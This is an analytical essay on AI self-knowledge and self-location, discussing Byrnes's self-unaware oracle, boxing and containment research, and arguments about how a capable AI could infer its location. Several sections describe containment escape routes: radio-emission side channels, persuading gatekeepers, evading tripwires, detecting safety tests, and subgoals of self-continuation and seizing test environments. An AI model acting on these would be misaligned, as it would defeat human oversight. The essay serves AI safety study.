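# Whether a Capable AI Would Learn What It Is, Where It Runs and How It Can Affect the World

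## What an AI could know about itself

Self-knowledge in an artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of true beliefs that a system holds about itself and can use, covering what it is, what it runs on, where it is and what its outputs do. Writers on AI risk usually assume that a very capable system will have all of this. The AI safety writer Steven Byrnes stated this assumption in August 2019, during an online exchange about how an AI that began with only a robotic arm might end up controlling drones or trading stocks. He wrote that a superintelligent AI, one that is far better than people at nearly everything, will work out what it is, where it is, how it works and what all its output channels are, unless there is some strong reason to believe otherwise.

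Byrnes was reporting a common view. He also argued for it, roughly on the grounds that a system with long-term goals in the world will learn any useful capability within its reach. The proviso at the end of his sentence matters because earlier the same summer he had proposed an exception in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), a sketch of a predictor with no concept of "me". By "output channels" he meant any way in which the system can affect the rest of the world, whether intended, like text on a screen, or unintended, like the radio signals that a computer's memory gives off as it works.

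### Seven separate beliefs

The assumption runs several claims together, and a system could satisfy some of them and fail others. Suppose that a company runs a question-answering program called Tern on a server in Rotterdam. People type questions and read the replies on their screens. If Tern had complete self-knowledge, it would believe all of the following:

1. Tern is a computer program.
2. Tern is one program in particular, with a certain maker, design and training history.
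3. Tern runs on chips of a certain make, with a certain amount of memory.
4. The server that runs Tern stands in Rotterdam.
5. Tern's replies appear on screens, where people read them.
6. Tern's computing also gives off heat and faint radio signals, and some replies take longer than others, so that an outsider could learn something from any of these.
7. I am Tern.

None of these guarantees any other. Tern might infer from the tone of the questions that it is a program, without knowing which one. Its name alone would not tell it that it is a program, since Tern could also be a person's surname. It might know its name and maker, because the company states them at the start of every conversation, and still be wrong about the chips, since the same program can run on several kinds. Byrnes, answering a critic of his proposal, gave the example of a system that believes it is "probably implemented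 on some physical hardware somewhere" without knowing what the hardware is. Tern could not work out the city from the chips, because identical chips are used in data centres all over the world, and a user who mentions the server room in Rotterdam reveals nothing about the chips.

A program could likewise use an output channel without knowing about it, or know about one channel and not another. One program could compute good replies while its picture of the world included nothing about anyone reading them. Another could know a lot about its readers but not that processors emit radio waves. A third might know from engineering textbooks what a server like Tern's emits, but not whether its text ever reaches a screen.

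These beliefs are logically independent, but in practice one may lead quickly to the next. For example, a system that knows its own name could learn the city from a single news story. Much of the dispute is about how much a real system would learn through such inferences.

The seventh belief differs in kind from the rest and has its own philosophical literature. Sider's *Perry on the Essential Indexical* quotes the philosopher John Perry's account of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry had known all along that somebody was spilling sugar, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe that he was that shopper. He called such beliefs "locating beliefs", which Cohen's handout *Perry* (2008) explains as beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia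 of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* distinguishes beliefs about one's own position in the world from beliefs about how the world is in itself. From here on, self-location means the "who" part, the step from knowing that some system exists to knowing "that system is me". Tern could take that step and still not know which city it was in.

*Self-Awareness*, a taxonomy that a researcher wrote at OpenAI in July 2022 and later published as a blog post, applies the idea of self-location to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue it. A model self-locates if its beliefs about what a certain named model should predict or do are connected to what it actually predicts or does. One invented example, OracleBot, has read a vast amount about OracleBot and can even report on its own inner workings. But it doesn't locate itself in its picture of the world,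 so it treats the news that OracleBot ought to do something as just another fact. Another, GamerFriend, which plays video games and chats with the other players, is nearly the opposite. Its makers removed facts about neural networks and the company from its training data, and it barely understands what a computer is. Yet when a player mentions that longer conversations now earn GamerFriend more reward, it immediately becomes chattier. These thought experiments show that such combinations of self-knowledge and self-location are coherent, but not whether any real training process would produce them.

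The same taxonomy proposes a way to look for the bridge in a real model. Suppose a laboratory announces that, in its next model's training text, it will replace the personal details of anyone who asks with a "redacted for privacy" notice. On a forum, several people say they have asked. The tester then gives the new model a sentence in which one of these people is about to state their address, and compares the model's predictions before and after it reads the forum thread. If the redaction notice becomes a likely continuation only afterward, the model has apparently gone from "that laboratory's model should expect a redaction here" to expecting one itself. The evidence would be stronger if the model's predictions did not change for people who had asked every laboratory except this one.

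Here, a system "knows" where it runs if it holds that information and the information can guide what it does. This doesn't require consciousness. A ship's chart plotter marks the ship's position on the map and steers by it, and nobody supposes that the plotter feels anything. *Self-Awareness* notes that some philosophers tie self-awareness to consciousness and moral status, and its author came to prefer the more neutral term "situational awareness" for that reason.

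Researchers who test models now mostly use that term, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes three abilities: understanding one's own identity and capabilities, telling contexts such as testing and deployment apart, and acting rationally on both. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels, from recognising that one is an AI to predicting one's own behaviour. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls a model's understanding of itself "self-awareness" and uses "situational awareness" only for its understanding of its surroundings. These differences affect how test results should be read. The five levels in *The Reasoning Trap* don't cover chips, cities or radio emission, so a model could reach the top level and still not know half the list above.

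### Boxes, oracles and leaks

These distinctions matter most to people who would run a powerful AI before they know how it will behave. The usual precaution is boxing, which means restricting the system's inputs, outputs and physical connections. Tern is a modest example of an oracle, a system meant only to answer questions. The reference page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

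Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, gave the idea its first long examination. They considered physical barriers, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing but answer, and the weaknesses of the people who would talk to it. They concluded, cautiously, that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act. One reason for their caution is that an oracle's answers also affect the world, because people act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, went further in an informal argument that *Oracle AI* summarises. He argued that an oracle has a motive to seize computing power, because picking out true beliefs from a great many false ones is already a goal, and more computing power would serve it. However, this motive seems to require self-knowledge, since a system that does not know its thinking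 takes place on a computer has no evident reason to want a bigger one.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) later took up the engineering question in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They asked how to build a container for testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks. The container has to stop the AGI from tampering with its environment and keep the testers' observations trustworthy. Some measures are simple, like an off-button within reach. Others greatly limit what the system can do. An oracle that may only answer a few multiple-choice questions cannot talk its way out, but it is not very useful either. Persuasion is a serious worry. Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to release him although they stood to lose money, and others have repeated the result. This evidence about human gatekeepers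 comes from role-play and covers only the intended communication channel.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws. Every major product they examined that isolates one program from the rest of a computer had shown a critical flaw within the previous two years. They quote the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They partly agree, and see containment as a tool for testing systems that will need other safety properties later.

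Disconnecting the machine from every network does not isolate it completely, because information can still leak through side channels. A side channel carries information through the physical running of a program instead of through its designed inputs and outputs. Babcock and his co-authors describe an AGI that signals to someone outside by adjusting its computation to change the radio noise from its hardware. Information can also leak inwards. Byrnes gives the example of a race condition, a fault in which a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The result then depends on how the physical machine behaved at that moment, so information about the machine enters a calculation that was supposed to be about something else. If designers want a system to be ignorant of its hardware, an inward leak may matter as much as an outward one.

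Self-knowledge matters because an AI must know of a channel to plan to use it. To plan a radio message, Tern would have to know that memory traffic gives off radio waves, that its own computing determines the traffic, and that a receiver is somewhere in range. If it lacked any of this knowledge, it could not plan the message, however leaky the server was. Babcock and colleagues list subgoals that an AGI under test would be likely to develop, and these also depend on what the AGI knows. AGIs that know they exist and have goals would want AGIs like themselves to continue existing. Those that know they are being tested would want to take control of the test environment and to pass, even if the test is for a property they lack. Those that know or guess that there is a world outside would want to influence it, perhaps by copying themselves to other computers.

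The paper's own example is a reason not to rely too heavily on an AI's ignorance for protection. In it, an AGI's sole objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. It experiments with the game's bugs, which are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours, and uses them to run code on the game console, as human players have done. It then gets on to the host server, and discovers that humanity and the internet exist only after that, if at all. At each stage it exploits a flaw before it knows where that will lead. The story is speculative, but it illustrates how an AI might escape without planning to, which ignorance would not prevent.

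Containment engineers already rely on an AI's ignorance to a small extent. A tripwire is an automatic check that shuts the system down when it does something forbidden, and Babcock and colleagues want the AGI to be unable to inspect its tripwires in detail, even if it can otherwise examine itself. This hides only one part of the AGI's surroundings, and it would be much harder to keep the AGI from learning what it is, where it runs and how it can affect the world.

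### How a system comes by its picture of the world

Whether an AI could know about itself depends on how it learns. Its world-model is the part that represents the world and predicts what will happen. The world-model of an AI called Tern, for example, would include the fact that Rotterdam is a port. It is less clear whether the model would also include Tern, and whether it would represent Tern differently from other things.

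In predictive training, the training procedure hides part of the data, has the model guess it, and then adjusts the model to make the right answer slightly more likely. With text, the hidden part is typically the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, and the procedure strengthens those that were followed by reward. People seem to learn in both ways. Byrnes gives the example that the brain learns to predict what it will see, hear and feel next, and also learns that cake is good and death is bad.

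A reinforcement learner's actions change what it observes next, so it has a use for a representation of its own actions. For this reason, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* gives the traditional reinforcement learner as an example of a self-aware system. A model that guesses the next word of an old newspaper article doesn't change what comes next, because the article already exists. Byrnes drew the contrast again in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), where he judged the safety problems of purely predictive systems to be different in many respects and more promising.

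Tern, like most commercial assistants, would probably get both kinds of training. *Self-Awareness* describes what might happen then, using another hypothetical assistant, HelperBot, with an ordinary training schedule. HelperBot starts as a text predictor trained on plenty of documents about HelperBot. Its makers then train it further to book flights and edit documents. The policy "do what HelperBot should do" earns reward, so the training strengthens it, and the model learns to use what it knows about HelperBot to act as HelperBot.

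There are four positions on the assumption that Byrnes stated. The first accepts that a capable system with goals will find out what and where it is, so any containment must work even if the system understands how it is contained. The second is Byrnes's 2019 proposal to build a predictor whose world-model gives the predictor itself no special place, so that it could read about its own server and never conclude "that is me". The third is to keep the facts from the system by running it inside a simulated world or restricting the data it learns from. The fourth is to let the system know its situation in full, but train it so that it gains nothing from the effects of its answers on the world.

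## The case that a capable AI will find out what and where it is

Four arguments support the view that a capable AI will learn what it is and where it runs. The first is that a good reasoner can learn a lot from a little data. The second is that self-knowledge would be useful to the AI. The third is that facts depend closely on one another, and the fourth is that no one can improve a system's reasoning without also improving its reasoning about itself. Each argument faces a serious objection, and few of their steps are based on measurements.

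### Inference from very little data

Yudkowsky made the case about data in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People record each change as a bit. When the changes stop after about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, which fit a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. Physicists spend years on this single picture, and two theories survive, one of which treats it as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years after the first and matches that theory. After the third, the physicists have to make a major revision to the laws of motion they had guessed, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

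These people are in the position of a boxed AI, and they learn much about what and where they are. They become reasonably sure that their universe is a simulation on a computer in the senders' world. They work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and eventually persuade the senders to give them internet access. Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists learn far less from evidence than is possible. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

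In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in detail to Yudkowsky's apple example. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the system would rate Newton's law of gravity as highly likely after three frames, and Einstein's as fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. titotal grants that the first few frames teach a great deal, since two could reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions and a third could show that objects accelerate. But titotal argues that later frames quickly become less informative, and that frame 2,001 of a fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More pixels don't help either if they have no bearing on the question, so a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is no better than a picture from a toy camera.

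titotal's main point is that finding a law requires isolating the variables in it. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On the webcam they simply fall side by side, which is, if anything, evidence against a law by which masses attract. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal then revealed that the two pictures in the essay, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics, and that neither program contained Newton's law or Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

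This seems right against the strong reading of Yudkowsky's sentence. But he asked only that general relativity be on the list. Some of titotal's readers defended that weaker version, arguing that Einstein's equations are quite short for anyone fluent in the geometry. Another reader noted that the law of gravity is the short part of any hypothesis about the video, and that most of the rest must describe the planet, the camera and how the planet produces an image in the camera. This point matters more for self-knowledge, because it suggests that a system might have the right physics and still know little about its own situation.

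Tern's situation also differs from the webcam's because Tern needs an address rather than a law of nature to find out where it runs, and an address takes very little information. According to *That Alien Message*, one new bit can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that has no correlation with a quantity carries no information about it. Suppose Tern knows that it runs at one of 10,000 sites and has no reason to favour any of them. Singling out one takes log2(10,000) bits, or about 13.3, so fourteen halvings would be enough.

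Ordinary office work could supply that much. The shares in this example are invented:

| Clue | Share of the remaining sites that fit | Bits gained | Sites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time stamps show a working day in one time zone | 1 in 24 | 4.6 | about 417 |
| Most questions arrive in Dutch | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | about 21 |
| A file mentions a burst water main beside the server building | 1 in 21 | 4.4 | 1 |

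The order of the clues affects how much each one adds. If Tern noticed the Dutch first, the time stamps would add almost nothing, because most Dutch speakers live in one time zone. A single file naming the site would supply all 13.3 bits. Two characters of ordinary text take up 16 bits of storage, and one grid in Yudkowsky's story holds about 300,000 times as many bits as Tern needs.

However, the time stamps and the Dutch are evidence about Tern's users, not about where Tern runs. If people in Rotterdam were sending their questions to a server in Oregon, both clues would suggest the wrong continent. The clues also help only a system that already knows which sites fit them. Tern probably knows this because it learned from a great deal of text, but a system that had the same inputs and knew no geography would learn nothing about its location from the water main.

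If a system's inputs carry no information about its site, intelligence won't help it find out where it is. Suppose Tern receives only sums to work out, and a fixed procedure would send the same sums at the same moments to any of the 10,000 sites. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a site given the data is its earlier probability multiplied by P(data | site) / P(data). Here that ratio is exactly 1 for every site, so after a million sums Tern would still give each site a probability of 1 in 10,000. This condition is strict, because "data" includes everything that enters the calculation, such as the exact time a message arrives or a glitch in the hardware. It also hides only the location, and a system that received nothing but sums might well guess that it was some kind of calculator.

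Readers of the story ran the closest thing to a test of it in 2022. One of them posted a binary file, pretended it came from aliens, and gave the others two weeks to find the process behind it. They took two days, and one of them wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly. The organiser thought afterwards that the puzzle had been too easy. The file's 2,095 numbers were in the standard format of ordinary computers, and they recorded the whole run of the process rather than a few measurements from something larger.

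In a related challenge, the file was supposed to be raw output from an alien sensor. The solver recovered a picture from under the artificial noise and noticed blocky traces of JPEG compression, a sign that the picture had once been an ordinary image file. The challenge's maker admitted to never having checked for such traces. A boxed AI might similarly discover something about its makers that they never meant to reveal. But recognising the traces required prior knowledge of JPEG files. Both puzzles tested people with a lifetime of knowledge, so they are weak evidence about a mind that starts with almost none.

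### Learning whatever is useful

In the same exchange, Byrnes supported his statement about self-knowledge with a more general claim. He wrote that any capability is either permanently out of a system's reach by design, completely useless to it, or something it will very likely learn if it has long-term goals in the real world. Learning may take time and effort, he argued, but AIs are not lazy unless someone programs them to be. He compared the system to himself, saying that if his life's goal required a forklift, he would learn to use one, and if he was clumsy, he would drive it slowly or design an autopilot.

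It matters in this argument that the goals are long-term. Suppose that Tern would need 1,000 hours of computing to learn how its server divides up its work, and that the knowledge would then save it an hour a day. Over ten years it would save about 3,650 hours, but within a single conversation it could not make up for the 1,000 hours spent learning. The further ahead a system's goals reach, the less that initial time matters. Self-knowledge would also help with almost any long-term goal. A system with a goal for next year has a reason to find out who could switch it off before then, and where it might get more computing power. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different final goals to require the same intermediate steps.

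The argument fails for a system without long-term goals. If Tern only predicts text, a fact is useful to it only if it makes the next word easier to guess, and the address of the server rarely does. A separate argument holds that the simplest model of the data would include the predictor itself, but that argument depends on simplicity, not usefulness. A system might also only have the goal of answering the current question. If someone asks Tern what the weather will be like here tomorrow, the city is useful to it, but the radio signals from its memory are not. So the argument does not cover every capable system, and Byrnes's wording allows for his self-unaware oracle.

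Even a system with long-term goals can choose to learn something only if it first suspects that there is something worth learning. Byrnes can decide to learn to drive a forklift because he has heard of forklifts. Tern could not decide to study its own radio emissions without some inkling that computers have them, though a system that has read engineering textbooks would have that inkling. Training can instil a skill without this foresight, but only if the skill earns reward during training, and a question-answering program isn't rewarded for modulating radio noise. The usefulness argument therefore applies to obscure output channels only when combined with the argument about data.

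Byrnes's correspondent had a different objection, suspecting that each new kind of input or output has its own "hefty computational threshold", so the channels a system starts with would greatly affect how dangerous it could become. The intuition came from Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving, which people do without effort, are much harder for computers than many tasks that people find difficult. On this view, people link doing with learning only because so much of their own doing and learning is unconscious. A brilliant AI with one robotic arm might still be far from able to fly a drone.

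This objection is more convincing for skills than for facts. Learning that a server is in Rotterdam is very different from learning to drive a forklift. The objection works better against the last step in using a hidden channel. To send a radio message, Tern would have to control its memory traffic precisely, perhaps without knowing whether anything had got through. But needing a lot of effort only delays a system that keeps trying. Neither side of the exchange offered a measurement of such a threshold, and the correspondent called the idea an intuition.

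#### Limits set by the interface

A more precise version of the reply comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with sensors and actuators. *Interface-bound agents #2* (billjackson7, 2026) applies it to AIs with a narrow interface, such as a single motor. An environment is observable if an agent can infer its full state from the sensor readings, and controllable if the agent can push it into any state. In the simplest models, the state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the agent's output, and the sensors read y(t) = Cx(t). The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the agent's output changes it, and C describes how the sensor readings depend on it.

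Observability requires that a fact the AI does not observe directly affect something it does observe. To infer the fact, the AI must also know, or be able to learn, the rule that connects the two. In an invented example, an AI called Tern receives one number an hour, the temperature of its server room. Each hour the room's new temperature is 0.9 times the old one plus b times the temperature outdoors. If b is 0.1 and two successive readings are 30 and 28 degrees, the old temperature contributed 27 degrees (0.9 × 30) and the weather contributed 1, so it is 10 degrees outside. From a year of such inferences, Tern would learn a good deal about the local climate and hence about where it is. If b is zero, because the cooling system cancels every effect of the weather, the readings are the same whatever happens outdoors, and Tern cannot infer the outdoor temperature from them.

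The next essay, *Interface bound agents #3*, adds two results from information theory. A noisy channel has a maximum rate in bits per second, equal to its bandwidth times log2(1 + signal/noise). An estimate computed from a sensor reading cannot contain more information about the world than the reading did. An AI that receives one sound sample per second could follow slow Morse code, but it could not recover speech, which needs thousands of samples per second. Outputs are similarly limited. A robot that must arrange ten objects on an eight-by-eight grid has to specify 60 bits, which takes a minute at one bit per second. If vibration shifts the objects within about ten seconds, the robot cannot get them all into place, however intelligent it is.

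billjackson7 is new to control theory and expects to have some details wrong, but both theorems are standard, and the examples are sound as illustrations. They don't do much to keep a system ignorant of its location. At one bit per second, 13.3 bits take 14 seconds to arrive. The theorems also limit only what comes in through the sensor, and a system that has already read most of the internet brings its knowledge of the world with it. On the output side, the number of bits limits how finely an agent can steer events, not how large they are. A single "yes" from an oracle might start a war. billjackson7 sets aside cases in which an AI uses its narrow interface to cause something huge, such as by emailing the design of a virus to a laboratory that would make it.

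The limits also assume that the interface stays as it is. An agent might widen it a little and use the new access to widen it again, for example by persuading people to install better sensors that they would also find useful. billjackson7 calls this the "recursive privilege escalation hypothesis" and leaves open whether it is true. The control-theory version describes a different kind of obstacle from the one Byrnes's correspondent had in mind, which was the amount of computation required. A better or more patient system could overcome that, but no system can learn an unobservable fact, so such knowledge belongs among the capabilities that Byrnes described as out of reach by design. To make Tern's location unobservable, the designers would have to break every link between the site and Tern's inputs, and keep them all broken.

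### Facts that give one another away

Designers might prefer to remove one fact from the system's picture of the world and leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky (2015) explained in *Epistemic exclusion* why this is difficult. An epistemic exclusion would stop an AI from modelling one particular part of reality, or let it do so only crudely. An AI that can modify itself would also have to not want to undo the exclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such an exclusion.

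Yudkowsky asked how one could make an AI that was very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement. The difficulty is that those contents affect things outside the basement. The electricity meter might show a steady extra load, and a grocer might deliver far more meat than the kitchen could hold. To predict the meter and the deliveries well, the AI would need some variable that stood for a constant load and a lot of cold storage. That variable would do the same job as a representation of a freezer in the basement, even if the designers had forbidden one. Yudkowsky expected many simple attempts to fail in this way, because building the substitute helps the AI predict everything else more accurately.

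His other example is a first-rate mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. Anyone who knows the usual test for divisibility by nine will add the digits, get 9, and see that 333 is not prime. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the mathematician ignore the test whenever it saw 333. Even then, it would sometimes have to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, and the answer would reveal that 333 is not prime. To hide one fact, the designers would have to restrict the methods that lead to it, which the mathematician needs for its other work.

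The two examples fail for different reasons, and Tern's beliefs about itself differ in the same way. The factors of 333 follow from arithmetic alone, so any competent mathematician can find them without data. To learn what the basement contains, the AI needs specific evidence, and it would remain ignorant if the meter and the grocer provided none. Tern's city is like the basement, so withholding evidence about it could work. The fact that Tern is a program is somewhat more like the factors of 333, because a system that knows what language models do, and notices that it receives text and returns text very fast, already has most of what it needs to work this out.

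Substitutes would also make it harder to hide the city from Tern. If the designers delete Rotterdam from its training text but Tern still has to predict network delays, local power prices and its users' working days, it might come to represent a large port in the Netherlands with the right weather and holidays. It would lack only the name, and for many purposes that is as good as knowing the city. Whether real models do this is an empirical question, and researchers have tested whether language models can infer facts censored from their training data. Yudkowsky had no such results in 2015 and presented his expectation as an intuition.

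He also conceded that anyone who wanted an exclusion in practice would have a particular reason for it, and that an imperfect exclusion would be good enough for that purpose. This weakens the argument considerably, because the AI need not combine total ignorance of one thing with perfect prediction of everything else. If the designers are willing to have an AI that predicts the electricity meter badly, the pressure to reinvent the freezer largely disappears. An oracle for chemistry questions would lose very little by being bad at predicting delays on its own network, but an assistant that had to maintain the server it runs on would lose much more. So the connections between facts show only that designers would have to give up some accuracy on nearby questions, not that a capable AI must know where it is. How much accuracy they would give up depends on what they want the AI for.

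### Reasoning and learning turned inward

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the most recent of the four arguments, which is that rules of inference work the same way whatever their subject. A model that can infer something about gold from facts about metals can use the same rule to infer something about itself from facts about AI systems. The researchers conclude that laboratories cannot make a model better at reasoning about the world without making it better at reasoning about its own nature, training and circumstances.

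They describe three routes, one for each classical kind of reasoning. A model could use deduction to draw conclusions from what it already believes about itself. It could use induction to notice patterns across many conversations, for example that some people probe methodically for weaknesses, and generalise that these people are testers. They think abduction, which means inferring the best explanation, is perhaps the most dangerous. A model that notices it has no internet access, no memory of earlier conversations and no knowledge of events after a certain date might explain this by supposing that it is a language model trained on a fixed body of text.

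One of their sample deductions shows how much the conclusion depends on facts about tests and ordinary conversations. Its premises are that safety tests involve a series of increasingly sensitive questions and that this conversation involves such a series, and it concludes that this is probably a safety test. They present this as deduction, but it has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A", which is not valid. The series can still be good evidence of a test, depending on the numbers. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is a test, that 90% of tests escalate in this way, and that 5% of ordinary conversations do too. In 10,000 conversations there would be 90 escalating tests and 495 escalating ordinary conversations, so the chance that an escalating one is a test is only about 15%. A more careful reasoner would need these figures to judge how likely a test was, and knowing them would make it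 less inclined to think that it was under test.

The formal part of the paper has a similar gap. Sahoo and colleagues first prove that an inference rule is valid for statements about oneself exactly when it is valid for statements about anything else, which follows from the definition of validity. They then claim that any general improvement in a model's reasoning about the world will carry over to its reasoning about itself, because the same parts of the network process both. This is a claim about what training does to real models, so it needs experiments, and the paper reports none. A model could learn a valid rule and still apply it unreliably in subjects where it has had little practice.

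Finally, they argue that no general method could improve reasoning about the world and provably leave reasoning about the self unimproved, because no existing method excludes the self as a subject. But the lack of such a method today does not show that one is impossible. They also propose that situational awareness grows in proportion to (1 + d)(1 + i)(1 + a) − 1, where d, i and a are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction. The formula gives 33.1% if all three improve by 10%, and 30% if only one improves by 30%. They conclude that balanced progress is disproportionately dangerous, but the difference is small and they do not fit the formula to any data.

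The remaining claim is plausible but conditional, because the main theorem assumes that the model already has some premises about itself. Without any, it would have nothing to reason from. Sahoo and colleagues reply that today's leading models have plenty, since they can name their developers and state when their knowledge ends. They argue that removing such statements from the training text would not be enough, because every conversation contains more. An agent with permission to run commands can also look up what machine it is on. The condition therefore holds for systems like these, but it hardly holds for the calculator that receives only sums, which would reach few new conclusions about itself even if it reasoned better.

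The paper is also more moderate than its talk of impossibility suggests. Sahoo and colleagues do not claim that current models are dangerously aware of their situation, or that research on reasoning should stop. They accept that partial measures could help, such as limiting the model's access to premises about itself, penalising chains of reasoning about itself during training, or steering its internal activity away from the subject. They compare these to making a lock harder to pick. They object to a stronger barrier partly because a system would need some self-awareness to recognise which of its thoughts were about itself. But a separate program could do this if it could read those thoughts.

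#### Whether learning requires a model of oneself

In a related argument, a participant in an online discussion of oracles reasoned that an oracle must learn new things to answer hard questions, that learning is a form of self-modification, and that a system cannot modify itself well without a good model of itself. The participant allowed that someone might build a system that looked for gaps in its knowledge and ways to fill them, but never considered that more computing power could help it answer faster. But the two kinds of thinking seemed closely related to the participant, who found it hard to see how anyone would train a system to do one and not the other.

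A system's model of the gaps in its own knowledge can be very simple. Consider a program that sorts photographs of shells into two species and can ask an expert to label some of them. It gives one photograph a 50% chance of being the first species and another a 99% chance. Its uncertainty is 1 bit about the first photograph and about 0.08 bits about the second, so it requests a label for the first. The program can find and fill this gap efficiently without knowing that it is a program, let alone where it runs. Ordinary predictive training doesn't even require a model to identify its own gaps, because a separate procedure adjusts it.

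The argument is stronger for a system that plans its own research. To decide whether to search for a proof or read the literature first, the system needs to estimate how long its own search will take. That depends on its speed, which depends on its hardware. A designer could supply the estimate without mentioning hardware, for example "this kind of search takes four hours". But a system that noticed the estimate was wrong and looked for the reason would be investigating its own hardware.

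The participant's deeper worry was that training a system for general ability will tend to produce an agent, because planning towards goals is useful for so many tasks. An oracle might then acquire goals that nobody intended, and if those goals were long-term, the usefulness argument would apply to it after all. The participant asked for a concrete way to train a powerful oracle that would reliably contain no such agent, and the other person in the discussion had none to suggest.

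## The self-unaware oracle, a predictor with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* attempts to describe a powerful oracle that does not try to influence the world. Byrnes published it in July 2019 and labelled it preliminary brainstorming. He called a system self-unaware if its world-model does not specially flag the system itself, any part of it or any of its consequences. Such a system could still have true beliefs about the make of its chips, the city it runs in and the people who read its answers, as long as it held them in the same way as its beliefs about volcanoes and did not recognize that they were about itself.

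Byrnes imagines an oracle that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and is trained to predict a huge body of data, perhaps everything on the internet. It may learn from the news that a new AI project is using that supercomputer, but it draws no conclusion about itself, because its world-model contains nothing for the word "me" to refer to. When it organises its knowledge of anthropology, its world-model doesn't record that it is doing so. Byrnes admitted that he found this unintuitive.

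He had three kinds of predictor in mind. One was a descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Another was a program modelled only loosely on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, because a real neocortex can learn about itself by moving muscles and watching what happens. The last was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data and cannot run on any real computer.

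### Asking it a question

A self-unaware oracle does not know that it has inputs and outputs, so ordinary, unintelligent code has to query it. Byrnes suggested a program that searches the world-model for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. The program writes the scenario to disk and stops. If a university scientist in the scenario combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, people can then do the same.

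He wrote "least improbable" because any detailed story about the next ten years is very unlikely. Suppose the world-model gives a probability of 1 in 50,000 to the story about X and Y, and 1 in 2 million to a story in which a retired plumber finds a cure in his garage. The search returns the story about X and Y because it is 40 times as likely. A plan that eliminated cancer by killing the patients should rank far lower than either, since the search looks for things that ordinary people might plausibly do.

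Byrnes saw one way this could go wrong. A scenario might describe a cure but leave out the plague the same chemical would start, because the search treated the plague as irrelevant. He would reject scenarios with outlandishly small probabilities and ask follow-up questions about lifespan, the environment and how the drug affects cells. He expected the answers to be imperfect but never manipulative. However, follow-up questions help only if someone thinks of the right ones. The method also assumes that engineers can search a world-model for events. With a language model, they can mostly just supply text and see how it continues. Byrnes offered prompting as a rough equivalent, using a sentence about scientists finally discovering a cure in 2030, but the most likely continuation might come from a short story or a hoax.

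Later questions are harder. Suppose people publish the cancer cure and the oracle keeps reading the internet, where newspapers now widely cover the oracle in Mexico. To predict the news, it has to predict that oracle, perhaps with the help of its own source code. It cannot do so perfectly, because a perfect prediction would contain a simulation of the oracle, which would contain another, and so on without end. So it builds a rough model from information any outsider could have, and its predictions about itself may well be wrong. If someone now asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it may return a story in which scientists in Mexico get the cure from their oracle.

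Byrnes argued that the oracle has no motive to manipulate anyone, but that it would give a manipulative answer if it believed the oracle in Mexico was manipulative, because it would be predicting that oracle's words. He thought such a belief would be a bizarrely specific error that came out of nowhere. This seems too confident, because a predictor that had read the internet could get the belief from decades of fiction about scheming computers, or from the serious literature on how an oracle might manipulate people.

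As a precaution, he proposed asking for the least improbable scenario in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure. He also thought that people could improve the oracle by showing it a recording of its own computation and asking, in the third person, how scientists might make this type of system better.

### Whether facts can add up to "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes claimed that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. This parallels David Hume's view that no statement about how things are entails a statement about how they ought to be. Two philosophers had argued for something close to Byrnes's claim in 1979.

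In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that they lack a kind of knowledge other than knowledge of facts about the world. A god would gain it by ascribing a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

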